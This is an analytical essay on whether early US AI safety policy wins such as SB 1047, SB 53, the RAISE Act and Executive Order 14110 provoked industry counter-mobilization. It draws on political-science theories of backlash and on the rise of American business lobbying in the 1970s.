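# Backlash and Counter-Mobilization as a Cost of Early AI Safety Policy Wins

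## The policy wins and what counts as backlash

AI safety policy is the part of AI regulation that deals with severe harm from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons, large automated cyberattacks, or a model acting outside its developer's control. Since 2023 its advocates in the United States have won an executive order, a federal institute and two state laws, while a third state bill passed the legislature but was vetoed. In the same years, investors, executives and politicians who think such rules do more harm than good have organized against them. Political scientists call this kind of reaction backlash. How much of it the wins caused, and whether they were worth it, matters for strategy. If early rules create opposition that would not have formed otherwise, advocates have a reason to wait.

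The case of Alex Bores shows the problem on a small scale. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which requires the largest AI developers to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That summer a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. In mid-November, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill, the fund named Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group on the other side, congratulated him. Bores (2026) recalls that the fund first pledged "millions" against him, then raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. Hochul signed the act on December 19, and Bores lost his primary the following June. This sequence does not settle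 whether the RAISE Act brought that money into politics or whether it would have come anyway and been spent against another target.

### Five measures, 2023 to 2025

Five measures account for most of what American advocates won or nearly won in these years. The near-win was SB 1047, which passed both houses of the California legislature before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

| Measure | Dates | What it required | Who backed it |
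|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 30, 2023 | Reports to the federal government on the training, security and safety testing of the largest models | President Biden |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 1, 2023 | Nothing of companies; its job was to develop standards and tests for AI models | President Biden; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 28–29, 2024; vetoed September 29, 2024 | A safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits | State Senator Scott Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
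| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days | Wiener; Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action; the AI developer Anthropic |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with notice of incidents within 72 hours and a new state office to run the law | Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes |

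The executive order was by far the broadest of the five. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The core AI safety provisions are in section 4.2 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. These are general-purpose models that could, for instance, evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they guarded the model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in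 which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The AI Safety Institute supported this work from inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) tasked it with developing standards for safety, security and testing and with providing test environments. A year later, the department reported that the institute's consortium had about 280 members. Neither the order nor the institute needed a vote in Congress, so both were quick to win. For the same reason, they have no list of sponsors, which makes the role of AI safety advocates harder to document than in the state bills.

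SB 1047 placed the most extensive requirements on developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to adopt a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million in damage, and it let the state Attorney General sue. Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. Companies and their owners were divided. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill within about a week of OpenAI publicly opposing it. "The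 industry" is therefore an imprecise label for the bill's opponents, and even less precise for opponents of SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous while restricting large ones used for harmless purposes. He accepted the need for regulation ("Safety protocols must be adopted") and convened a group of experts to propose something better. SB 53 grew out of their report, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

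The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law does not define what counts as adequate. SB 53 dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate voted 37–0 for the bill and the Assembly voted 45–7 (California Legislature, 2025).

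New York's law moved in the same direction. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required third-party review of developers' protocols, the public radio station WRVO (2025) reported. Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended text closely tracks California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It is stricter in places. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services.

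### What counts as backlash

The political scientist Eric Patashnik defines backlash as mobilization against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to last or grow. In *Countermobilization* (2023), he looks for the causes in the policies themselves, which can provoke people by imposing losses on them or by overreaching. He counts attempted changes as well as completed ones, so a bill that a governor vetoes can also set off a backlash.

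Patashnik's definition requires an effect, which makes it harder to apply than it looks. Whether OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was part of a backlash depends on whether it hurt the bill's supporters. The campaign against Bores fits on timing, since it began between the RAISE Act's passage and signature. Its effect is less clear. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act himself, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In *Reactions to policy action* (2025), Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, who study climate policy, instead describe backlash as an abrupt negative reaction to policy action. A fund that grew steadily over several years and slowly wore down a law's supporters would meet Patashnik's definition but might well not meet theirs. For AI, slow backlash seems at least as important as the abrupt kind, so Patashnik's definition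 is more useful.

Counter-mobilization is the organized part of backlash, meaning the money, groups, lobbying and campaigns. If voters came to distrust the word "safety" without anyone organizing them, that would be backlash but not counter-mobilization. The clearest AI example of counter-mobilization is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

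A reversal is the repeal, override, suspension or gutting of something already won. Executive Order 14110 is a clear example. By the end of January 2025, the Federal Register (2025) had published an order from President Trump that treated it as revoked and directed officials to review all agency actions taken under it. The veto of SB 1047 was a defeat but not a reversal, because the bill had not become law. The RAISE Act is a less clear case. The March 2026 amendment formally repealed and replaced the text that Hochul had signed in December, but she and the legislators had agreed on amendments before she signed, so it makes more sense to call that a bargain over the terms of the win. The concessions in SB 53 belong in the same category.

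Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Trump issued an executive order with that aim a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Preemption can reverse policy wins in many states at once.

The provoked share is the fraction of the opposition's strength that would not have existed, or not so soon, without the policy push. If S is the strength of the opposition as it is, and S₀ what it would have been had nobody pushed for the rules, then

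provoked share = (S − S₀) / S.

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that donors would have given $75 million of Leading the Future's $125 million to some pro-industry fund even if no state had passed a safety bill. The provoked share would then be 50/125, or 40 percent. Nobody can observe S₀, the amount donors would have given anyway, and the fund's advertising is a poor guide to it because political ads focus on whatever moves voters, which may not be what moved the donors. Axios describes the ads against Bores as only partly about the RAISE Act, and a $1 million ad attacked his past work at the data company Palantir. Money that came in 2025 but would otherwise have arrived in 2027 also counts as provoked for those two years, even if the total never changes.

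### Three separate questions

People who argue over whether AI safety advocates pushed too early often conflate three questions: whether the policy wins provoked the opposition, whether the opposition reversed the wins, and whether the wins did more good than harm overall. Each question needs its own evidence.

To estimate what share of the opposition the wins provoked, we need to know how much would have arisen if nobody had pushed for them. The order of events helps only a little. Leading the Future appeared after the RAISE Act passed, which is consistent with the act having provoked it, but equally consistent with a fast-growing industry that would have started spending on elections anyway.

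Whether the opposition reversed a win depends on what caused the reversal. A new president may drop a predecessor's executive orders for reasons that have little to do with organized opposition such as AI super PACs. Opposition that the wins did provoke may also fail to reverse anything, as when the RAISE Act became law a month after the fund had singled out the bill's sponsor.

The sum depends on both of these and on how much good the rules did while they lasted and how much the surviving parts still do. Neither of the first two measures that good. The sum should also include what the attacked side gained from the opposition's campaign.

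A reversal alone does not show that a push was a mistake, because advocates who hold back get no rule at all. Executive Order 14110 stood for about fifteen months, long enough for the Commerce Department to staff the AI Safety Institute and gather its consortium. If nothing else had followed from the order, revoking it would have returned federal policy roughly to where it was in October 2023, and the only loss would have been the effort spent.

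The order may also have influenced later state bills. Its threshold of 10^26 operations reappears in SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The drafters probably took it from the order, but this is unproven, and they might have settled on a similar figure without it. The link from SB 1047 to SB 53 is easier to trace, because the Assembly committee's analysis follows it from the vetoed bill through the expert group to the new law. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and an advocate who cared most about audits could fairly call the result a loss. Still, California had no frontier AI law before the veto, and it has one now.

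A push is a mistake if it leaves things worse than they would have been without it, so the kind of reversal matters. Repeal mostly returns the law to its starting point, but federal preemption can leave things worse, because it may also stop states from acting later on matters where they were free to act before any safety bill passed. If AI safety laws caused a preemption that would not otherwise have happened, the harm could outweigh everything those laws achieved. Some of that harm would fall on people who had no part in the push, such as state legislators whose AI bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

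## How a new rule can create its own opposition

To bring on federal preemption, an AI safety law would first have to create opponents or strengthen existing ones. Political scientists have described several ways this can happen, most of which depend less on public opinion than on who has money at stake and who is already organized. These are relevant to AI because safety rules bind a small number of rich companies.

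### Losses, disturbances and leftover organizations

When a rule benefits many people a little and puts its costs on a few firms, the firms have far more reason to act than the beneficiaries. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains that people who share an interest often fail to work for it because each enjoys the result whether or not they helped. A small group can escape this problem because each member's stake is large, the members notice who is not contributing, and one of them may gain enough to fund the whole campaign alone.

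Suppose a hypothetical rule costs each of five AI developers $40 million a year and reduces risk for each of 300 million Americans by an amount worth $2 a year. The public gains $600 million a year and the developers lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. But if one developer can raise the chance of repeal by 25 percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbying, it can expect to save $10 million in the first year alone, while a citizen with $2 a year at stake has little financial reason to read the bill.

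By this logic, rules that cost developers little should provoke little opposition, and SB 53 costs them little. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to its main duties. A donor who spends millions to stop similar laws is probably worried about what might come next, such as a stricter version or fifty different state laws.

Olson's argument explains which groups can organize but not when they will. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) discusses it alongside a theory of timing that the political scientist David Truman offered in 1951. In Truman's account, economic or political change disturbs people's lives, and those affected talk to one another, realize that they share a problem and, if they feel strongly enough, form an association. That association may then disturb other people, who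 organize in turn, and the process continues until things settle. On this view, some counter-mobilization is the normal result of any successful advocacy campaign. But the growth of AI is itself a disturbance, so we can't use the theory to estimate how much of the opposition the safety rules provoked.

Truman thought groups formed more or less spontaneously, while Olson argued that they usually do not. To find out how groups start and survive, Walker surveyed national membership associations in 1980 and 1981 and received usable answers from 564 of them. He found that raising money from outside the membership mattered even more than attracting members. Walker left out corporations and unions, so the survey does not cover companies' own lobbying, but the finding fits Leading the Future well. A super PAC needs no members and a few wealthy patrons can pay for it, so the problem that stops ordinary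 citizens from organizing hardly arises.

A rule can also unite competing firms against it. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, cites how American businesses mobilized against the new regulations of the 1970s, and recommends that reformers write policies that divide their opponents' interests. SB 53 divided developers to a degree, intentionally or not, since Anthropic, one of the developers it binds, backed it.

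Organizations built for one fight can also outlast it. The article *Elite Mobilization* (2019) traces the modern movement against gay rights to a campaign in the late 1970s to repeal a nondiscrimination ordinance in the Miami area. The campaign's leaders then took the same organization to other cities. They had learned that the issue raised money and recruited supporters, so they had reasons to keep looking for new threats. Some groups that promoted a wave of state marriage bills in 1996, including the Family Research Council, went on to campaign against Iowa judges in 2010.

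A near-win can therefore set AI safety advocates back. A vetoed bill protects nobody, but the donors and staff its opponents gathered remain available for the next bill or for an unrelated election.

### Patashnik's theory of backlash

Patashnik combines much of this into one theory that starts from the design of the policy. He says that, besides losses and overreach, challenges to existing arrangements can trigger backlash when people are strongly attached to them. *Limiting Policy Backlash* also counts nonfinancial losses, including the belief that a policy shows too little respect for a group's values or status. An engineer who thinks of building technology as a public good might therefore resent a safety law that costs them no money.

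A grievance alone is not enough to mobilize opposition. In the Trending Globally podcast *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik describes motive, means and opportunity as the three ingredients of backlash. Means are the money, knowledge and organization that politics requires. Opportunity depends largely on whether other groups and politicians see something to gain by taking up the cause.

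His main example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which had all three. It required people to buy health insurance or pay a penalty, taxed expensive insurance plans and medical devices, and set standards that led insurers to cancel some existing policies. Many of those affected, such as health care providers and older people, were already organized. The Republican Party opposed the law as a bloc and gained more than 60 House seats that November. Patashnik argues that when one party makes a policy its signature and the other rejects it entirely, the backlash is likely to last, because parties are good at keeping fights going. Republicans later removed some of the most disliked provisions but never repealed the law, and their attempts to repeal it set off a backlash of their own.

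Patashnik contrasts two climate policies to show that design matters. The Obama-era cap-and-trade bill, which would have made companies hold permits for their emissions, met fierce opposition from the oil industry and conservative Tea Party groups. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied on subsidies instead and had met little public resistance when he spoke in January 2024. But Congress cut many of its clean-energy credits in 2025, after Republicans took power, so avoiding backlash does not guarantee that a policy will last.

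Patashnik also examines cases where a backlash seemed possible but did not happen. In 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and the public solidly supported him, according to Pew Research Center's *In Showdown with Air Traffic Controllers, the Public Sided with Reagan*. The controllers had a motive to fight back, but the firings wrecked their union and few people were willing to take their side. Another case is the federal rescue of failed savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender. The cost was large but spread across all taxpayers, so, as Olson's argument predicts, each had little reason to organize against it.

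The last case is harder to explain. A 1996 federal law barred people with drug felony convictions from certain welfare programs, as the Niskanen Center describes, and many states later restored their benefits. Under Patashnik's theory, helping a group that the public considers undeserving is likely to trigger backlash, yet no strong backlash followed. Perhaps too few people noticed the changes, or nobody with money saw a reason to object.

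These cases also show a weakness in the theory. When a backlash fails to appear, an analyst can nearly always find that one of the three ingredients was missing. The theory is more useful if someone writes down its predictions before the outcome is known.

Mallory SoRelle, a political scientist who reviewed Patashnik's book in 2025, doubts that every interest group defending its resources counts as backlash. Economists and political scientists already expect people who bear concentrated costs to fight them. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status. On that definition, a developer lobbying against audit requirements would be engaged in ordinary politics, and only the more ideological part of the opposition to AI rules would count as backlash. The label matters little for estimating the damage, because a lobbying campaign that defeats a law does the same harm whatever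 its motive.

### Wind turbines in Ontario

In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which expanded a program offering companies long-term contracts for wind power and ended local authorities' power to block turbines. Companies built where the wind was strong and landowners were willing. Communities couldn't refuse turbines or, in practice, compete for them, so the political scientist Leah Stokes could treat the placement of turbines almost as an experiment.

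Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, studied the 26 electoral districts with proposed or working wind projects. They contained 6,186 precincts with an average of 350 voters each. She compared the provincial elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011 with a model that can be written as

Yᵢₜ = α + γᵢ + δₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the Liberal share of the vote in precinct i in year t. The term γ accounts for permanent differences between precincts, and δ accounts for changes common to all precincts in an election year. D equals 1 if the precinct had a turbine or a proposal for one, β is the effect of having either on the Liberal share, and ε is the remaining error. The method works if the Liberal vote would have moved in parallel in both groups of precincts had there been no turbines or proposals.

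The Liberals lost about 4 to 5 percentage points in the 184 precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 points in the 52 with a working one. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where companies would propose turbines, and compared 354 precincts within three kilometers of a proposal with 354 similar ones farther away. The estimated loss was about 8 points, and the effect disappeared beyond three kilometers. The federal Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, lost only one or two points in the affected areas, so most voters seem to have known which government was responsible.

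All this added up to roughly 6,050 votes, and Stokes concludes that the turbines may not have changed the result in any single district. But the government had fallen one seat short of a majority, and journalists attributed the shortfall to rural anger about wind power. The government froze the program in 2012, which Stokes thinks was probably a response to the election. Two years earlier, 90 percent of respondents in a provincial poll had supported wind energy in their region.

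The study is strong evidence that voters sometimes punish a government for a specific policy. It is weaker evidence on how much of the anger was spontaneous, because by 2011 every district with a turbine had at least one anti-wind group putting up signs and protesting at Liberal events. The study also concerns a burden on people who live near turbines, and AI safety rules impose no such local burden. The nearest AI equivalent of a wind turbine is a data center, and neighbors who dislike one would be unlikely to blame a law about testing models.

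### Gay rights and public opinion

In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), Bishin, Hayes and two other political scientists examined whether gains in gay rights had produced the backlash that many commentators took for granted. They defined backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo.

In one experiment, 2,402 people recruited online each read one of four invented news stories, assigned at random. In one story, a court in Oregon legalized gay marriage; in another, the state legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, used for comparison, was about gun control. Participants then answered questions about how warmly they felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. If a policy win provoked backlash,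 those who read about legalization should have given more hostile answers than those who read about guns.

In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) found no backlash in their experiment, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favored social hierarchy, the groups most likely to react. An invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, so they also used a real event. On one day in June 2013, the Supreme Court struck down most of the federal Defense of Marriage Act and cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. In the following days, the researchers gave the control version of the survey to a new sample. The effects were tiny, and support, intensity and warmth did not differ from before the rulings.

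The online participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were not a representative sample of Americans, although the researchers say larger survey data support the result. A survey taken days after a ruling also cannot detect a reaction that takes years to build. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Elite Mobilization* lists earlier work that found that public support for legal gay relationships fell after some court decisions, including Lawrence v. Texas, the 2003 ruling that struck down laws against gay sex. But support for gay rights rose over the longer period, which is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting public backlash.

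Opposition to gay rights was nonetheless well organized. In April 2009 Iowa's supreme court legalized gay marriage, and in November 2010 voters removed three of the justices who had made that decision. No Iowa justice had lost a retention vote in the 48-year history of these votes, and newspapers called the result a backlash.

*Elite Mobilization* offers a different explanation based on who paid for the campaign. Six donations supplied $990,851, and only about 18 percent of the money came from inside Iowa, whereas angry citizens would be expected to give many small donations, mostly from within the state. In other states' contested elections of this kind between 2010 and 2014, the in-state share was almost 62 percent. The campaign began in August 2010, sixteen months after the ruling, when a politician who had just lost the Republican primary for governor took up the cause. Only about 27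 percent of Iowans had agreed with the court, so the organizers just needed existing opponents to turn over the ballot, where the question about the judges was printed, and vote no.

"Backlash" can refer to two different things. Voters may change their opinions or their votes because of a policy, as some did in Ontario. Or leaders, donors and firms who already opposed the policy may start spending money and organizing people who already agree with them. Bishin and colleagues use the word only for changes among the public, while Patashnik's definition covers both. Mass backlash should be visible in polls and election results. Counter-mobilization by elites should show up first in donations, lobbying and new organizations, sometimes without any change in the polls.

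Elite opposition is often easier for a policy to survive, because it leaves popular support in place and can push the policy's supporters to unite. But a campaign that begins with a few donors could in time change what ordinary voters think, particularly if a party adopts it. *Elite Mobilization* also cites research showing that attitudes toward transgender people shifted as party leaders took opposing sides.

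### What the theory predicts for AI rules

Taken together, these theories and studies suggest what to look for when an AI safety rule passes, or nearly does.

- Opposition should rise with visible costs to a few developers. SB 1047 should have provoked more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the AI Safety Institute should have provoked very little.
- The first signs should be large donations, new groups and lobbying by people with money in AI. A big, lasting drop in public support for safety rules right after a win would count against this.
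- Donations against a state legislator should come mostly from a few people outside the legislator's district. Many small local donations would point to a mass backlash instead.
- Firms should fight less effectively when a rule divides them. A rule that treats every developer alike, or that small firms expect to reach them next, gives them a shared complaint.
- Some opponents will have little to lose financially. If people see a rule as an insult to builders or as government overreach, exempting them from it may not satisfy them.
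- Opponents who lose in one place should try another. American politics offers plenty of alternatives, so a win in a state capitol may well lead to lobbying in Congress or the White House for preemption.
- A rule that one party claims as its own should face longer opposition than one with votes from both. SB 53's unanimous vote in the California Senate is a good sign by this test, though support in one state capitol says little about Washington.
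- Groups formed to defeat a bill should still be there after the bill is dead, with their donors and staff looking for another target.
- Politicians may retreat even when a rule cost them few votes. Ontario's government froze a popular program after an election in which the measured loss was about 6,000 votes, and legislators in other states could draw a similar lesson from Bores's defeat, whatever actually caused it.

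## American business after the regulations of the 1960s and 1970s

Patashnik's example of regulation uniting rival firms comes from the United States in the 1970s, and it is the precedent people cite most often when they warn reformers about backlash. In the usual account, Congress passed a wave of environmental, workplace and consumer laws, a corporate lawyer named Lewis Powell urged executives to fight back, and within a decade business dominated Washington. Much of this is accurate, but the executives also had other reasons to organize, and most of the laws are still in force.

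### The laws and the reaction

Congress passed laws on car and highway safety in 1966. The National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, took effect on January 1, 1970. By the end of that year President Nixon had also signed the Clean Air Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers most private workplaces. The Clean Water Act followed in 1972 over Nixon's veto, and the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. Kirkus Reviews, summarizing the political scientist David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), credits groups such as the Sierra Club and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organizations with pushing Congress to pass these laws.

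The historian Benjamin Waterhouse, who wrote *Lobbying America* (2014), thinks businesses reacted together because of how the laws were designed. Older regulation usually favored some companies over others. A railroad rule, for example, might protect existing lines from newcomers, so those lines would defend it. Environmental and consumer laws protected the public, and their costs fell on business in general, which gave companies with little else in common a shared grievance.

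Business leaders also felt unpopular. At a Chamber of Commerce luncheon in 1971, business owners staged a mock strike to portray themselves as the oppressed class. In 1975, three-quarters of Americans approved of Nader's efforts to keep industry "on its toes". That year, one executive said American capitalism was facing "its darkest hour", according to Financial History (2017).

Powell had expressed this mood four years earlier. On August 23, 1971, two months before Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court, Powell (1971) sent a confidential memorandum titled "Attack on American Free Enterprise System" to a friend at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association. He called Nader perhaps the most effective opponent of American business. He wanted the Chamber to recruit sympathetic scholars, monitor television for bias and build legal organizations to fight in court.

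The Business Roundtable, which led much of the later lobbying, instead grew out of a dispute over construction wages, according to Cronin's *The Rise and Decline of the Business Roundtable?* (2017). In June 1967 Roger Blough, the head of US Steel, halted building work at the company's plants so that workers striking against local contractors could not find jobs there. In May 1969, executives from companies including General Motors, General Electric and AT&T formed the Construction Users Anti-Inflation Round Table to hold down building costs. Blough agreed to lead it only if the chief executives took part in person. The group merged with a committee on labor law in October 1972 and with an informal circle of chief executives early the next year.

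The Roundtable had unusual access because chief executives took part personally. Half of its executive committee attended its first lobbying meeting, which was with the White House budget director, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the president's chief economic adviser. The Roundtable had only nine staff in 1974. A chief executive led each of its task forces, which covered subjects such as taxes, consumer issues and the environment, and that executive's company supplied the administrative help.

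### Offices, lobbyists and PACs

Before the 1970s many executives considered politics unseemly, or left it to public relations staff. That changed quickly, as three counts show.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations with public affairs offices in Washington | 100 in 1968 | More than 500 in 1978 |
| Firms with registered lobbyists in Washington | 175 in 1971 | Nearly 2,500 in 1982 |
| Corporate PACs | 89 in 1974 | 950 in 1979 |

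The figures for offices and lobbyists appear in Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), and those for PACs in Financial History. A corporate PAC, or political action committee, is much more restricted than a super PAC. It collects voluntary donations, mostly from a company's managers and shareholders, and passes them to candidates within legal limits.

The PAC count probably overstates how much new money entered politics. Corporations had long evaded the ban on corporate donations, for instance by paying managers special bonuses and expecting them to donate the money to the company's preferred candidate. Some of the 950 PACs must have replaced such arrangements. But the fourteenfold rise in lobbying over eleven years is too large to be mostly a change in how existing activity was recorded.

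### The defeats of 1978

Consumer advocates had wanted a federal consumer protection agency since 1969. It would have received complaints against companies and represented consumers when other agencies wrote their rules. The Business Roundtable set up a working group on the proposal in 1973. Because consumer protection was popular, the group avoided attacking it directly and worked with the agency's opponents in Congress to delay and weaken the bills. It also asked small companies to write to Congress as independent voices.

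The Roundtable also commissioned a poll that asked people to choose between creating an expensive new agency and making the existing ones work better. Unsurprisingly, 75 percent chose the second, and the Roundtable publicized the result widely. On February 8, 1978, the House rejected the agency by 227 votes to 189, although Democrats controlled Congress and President Carter supported the bill. Waterhouse calls the defeat "a sea change in politics" because the agency's creation had looked certain less than ten years before.

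Labor law reform failed four months later. The bill would have sped up union elections and raised the penalties for employers who broke labor law. The House passed it by 257 votes to 163 in October 1977. In the Senate, opponents filibustered it, and its supporters failed six times to get the 60 votes needed to end the debate. Cronin describes the coalition against the bill as unprecedentedly wide and its campaign as the first by business to mobilize employees and consumers at the local level. The House had already voted down a separate bill to let construction unions picket whole building sites, and President Ford had vetoed an earlier version of that bill.

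Business groups also persuaded Congress to weaken the Humphrey-Hawkins Act, a bill meant to guarantee full employment. *Shifting Coalitions* (Elinson 2015), a dissertation on business and the Republican Party, lists a cut in capital gains taxes among their victories and quotes Hacker and Pierson's judgment that 1977 and 1978 "marked the rapid demise of the liberal era".

Business had less success when it tried to change existing regulations. In the late 1970s the Roundtable asked its members for examples of harmful rules, with estimates of their cost, and lobbied for a general law to restrain the agencies. According to Cronin, Waterhouse thinks it made two tactical mistakes. It wanted to end the presumption that a new regulation is valid unless proven otherwise, which alarmed the bill's opponents. It also objected to lighter rules for small firms, and so lost allies in its own coalition.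 Carter dropped the general reform and settled for the Regulatory Flexibility Act, a narrower law that helped small businesses.

Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, was more helpful to business. He ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of rules costing $100 million or more, and set up a task force that asked the Roundtable to name the ten regulations most worth changing. He also put opponents of regulation in charge of the agencies. But the House, which Democrats still controlled, refused to write these changes into law. Reagan's approach also produced a backlash. Anne Gorsuch, his head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), resigned in 1983 during a scandal over toxic-waste cleanup, and he brought back the agency's first administrator to replace her.

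### What drove the executives

If the regulations caused businesses to mobilize, the mobilization should have started after they passed, focused on them, and taken a form that other events do not explain. The historical record supports only part of this.

**Wages and inflation.** The Roundtable's forerunner met in May 1969, before any of the major statutes of 1970, so those statutes cannot have caused its founding. Its members worried about construction wages, which were rising partly because the Vietnam draft had made workers scarce. Inflation had been climbing since 1965, and many managers blamed unions for it. The Roundtable also lobbied against the wage and price controls Nixon introduced in 1971, which 70 percent of the public supported. It did not take up the consumer agency until 1973.

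**Recession and the energy crisis.** Vogel dates the recovery of business influence to the stagnation that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Although struggling companies have less money to spend on politics, a weak economy makes officials more receptive to them. A legislator who would vote for an expensive rule in a boom has to think harder about it when prices and unemployment are rising, and the Roundtable deliberately presented regulation as a cost to consumers. Stagnation therefore does more to explain why lobbying succeeded than why companies began to lobby.

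In 1971 the United States imported more goods than it exported for the first time since the 1890s. Competition from imports makes it harder for a steel or car company to raise prices to cover the cost of complying with a rule, so it has more reason to fight the rule. But the Roundtable cited competitiveness mainly to ask for lower taxes on investment, and it later campaigned for freer trade. Foreign competition had little to do with the defeat of the proposed consumer agency.

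Changes in campaign finance law probably explain most of the timing of the boom in corporate PACs. Congress rewrote the rules in the early 1970s, then created the Federal Election Commission in response to the Watergate scandal. In 1975 the commission confirmed that corporate PACs were legal, and their number grew rapidly. Reformers who wanted to restrain money in politics had accidentally given companies a safe way to contribute it. These changes do not explain the Business Roundtable, which did not fund PACs, or the corporate offices in Washington, many of which opened before the ruling.

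Elinson adds that business had mobilized long before the environmental laws, winning major restrictions on unions in 1947 and 1959. He argues that its comeback in the 1970s depended on regaining influence within the Republican Party, a factor earlier scholars had treated as secondary to tools such as PACs. If he is right, some kind of counteroffensive was likely even without the Clean Air Act.

The provoked share therefore varies between parts of the mobilization. It looks close to zero for the founding of the Roundtable and modest for corporate PACs. It was much higher for the campaign against the consumer agency and for the alliance between large and small companies, which depended on a common enemy. Nobody has produced a credible figure for the whole mobilization. The order of events alone would suggest a share near 100 percent, which is certainly too high.

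### How much the Powell memorandum mattered

Powell's memorandum is central to the popular story, but the policy analyst Mark Schmitt noted in The American Prospect (2005) that most standard histories of American conservatism, and even a biography of Powell, left it out. He could trace only one institution directly to it, the Pacific Legal Foundation. The foundation opened in 1973 after the California Chamber of Commerce, following Powell's idea, recommended a nonprofit to answer public-interest lawsuits.

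Other supposed results of the memorandum are harder to attribute to it. By one account it "stirred up" the brewer Joseph Coors, but he had already committed money to what became the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Accuracy in Media, a group that monitored the press for liberal bias, was two years old when Powell proposed doing the same. Powell also expected the Chamber to do most of the work itself, which it didn't. Schmitt concluded that many people had started their own organizations, some of which failed, without a master plan.

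Twenty years later, the journalists David Sirota and Jared Jacang Maher answered Schmitt with archival material in The American Prospect (2025). In March 1973 the Chamber held a three-day conference at a Disney World hotel for a "Task Force on the Powell Memorandum", which had subcommittees on education, communications, politics and the courts. A permanent committee followed, and its November 1974 meeting brought together the president of the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, executives from CBS and General Motors, and representatives of the new Business Roundtable.

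An advertising executive on the committee was preparing a national campaign to build support for the American economic system. The Ad Council, the group behind the Smokey Bear fire-prevention campaign, ran it with the Commerce Department, using money from companies such as Mobil and Procter & Gamble. The Council distributed at least 14 million booklets illustrated with Peanuts characters.

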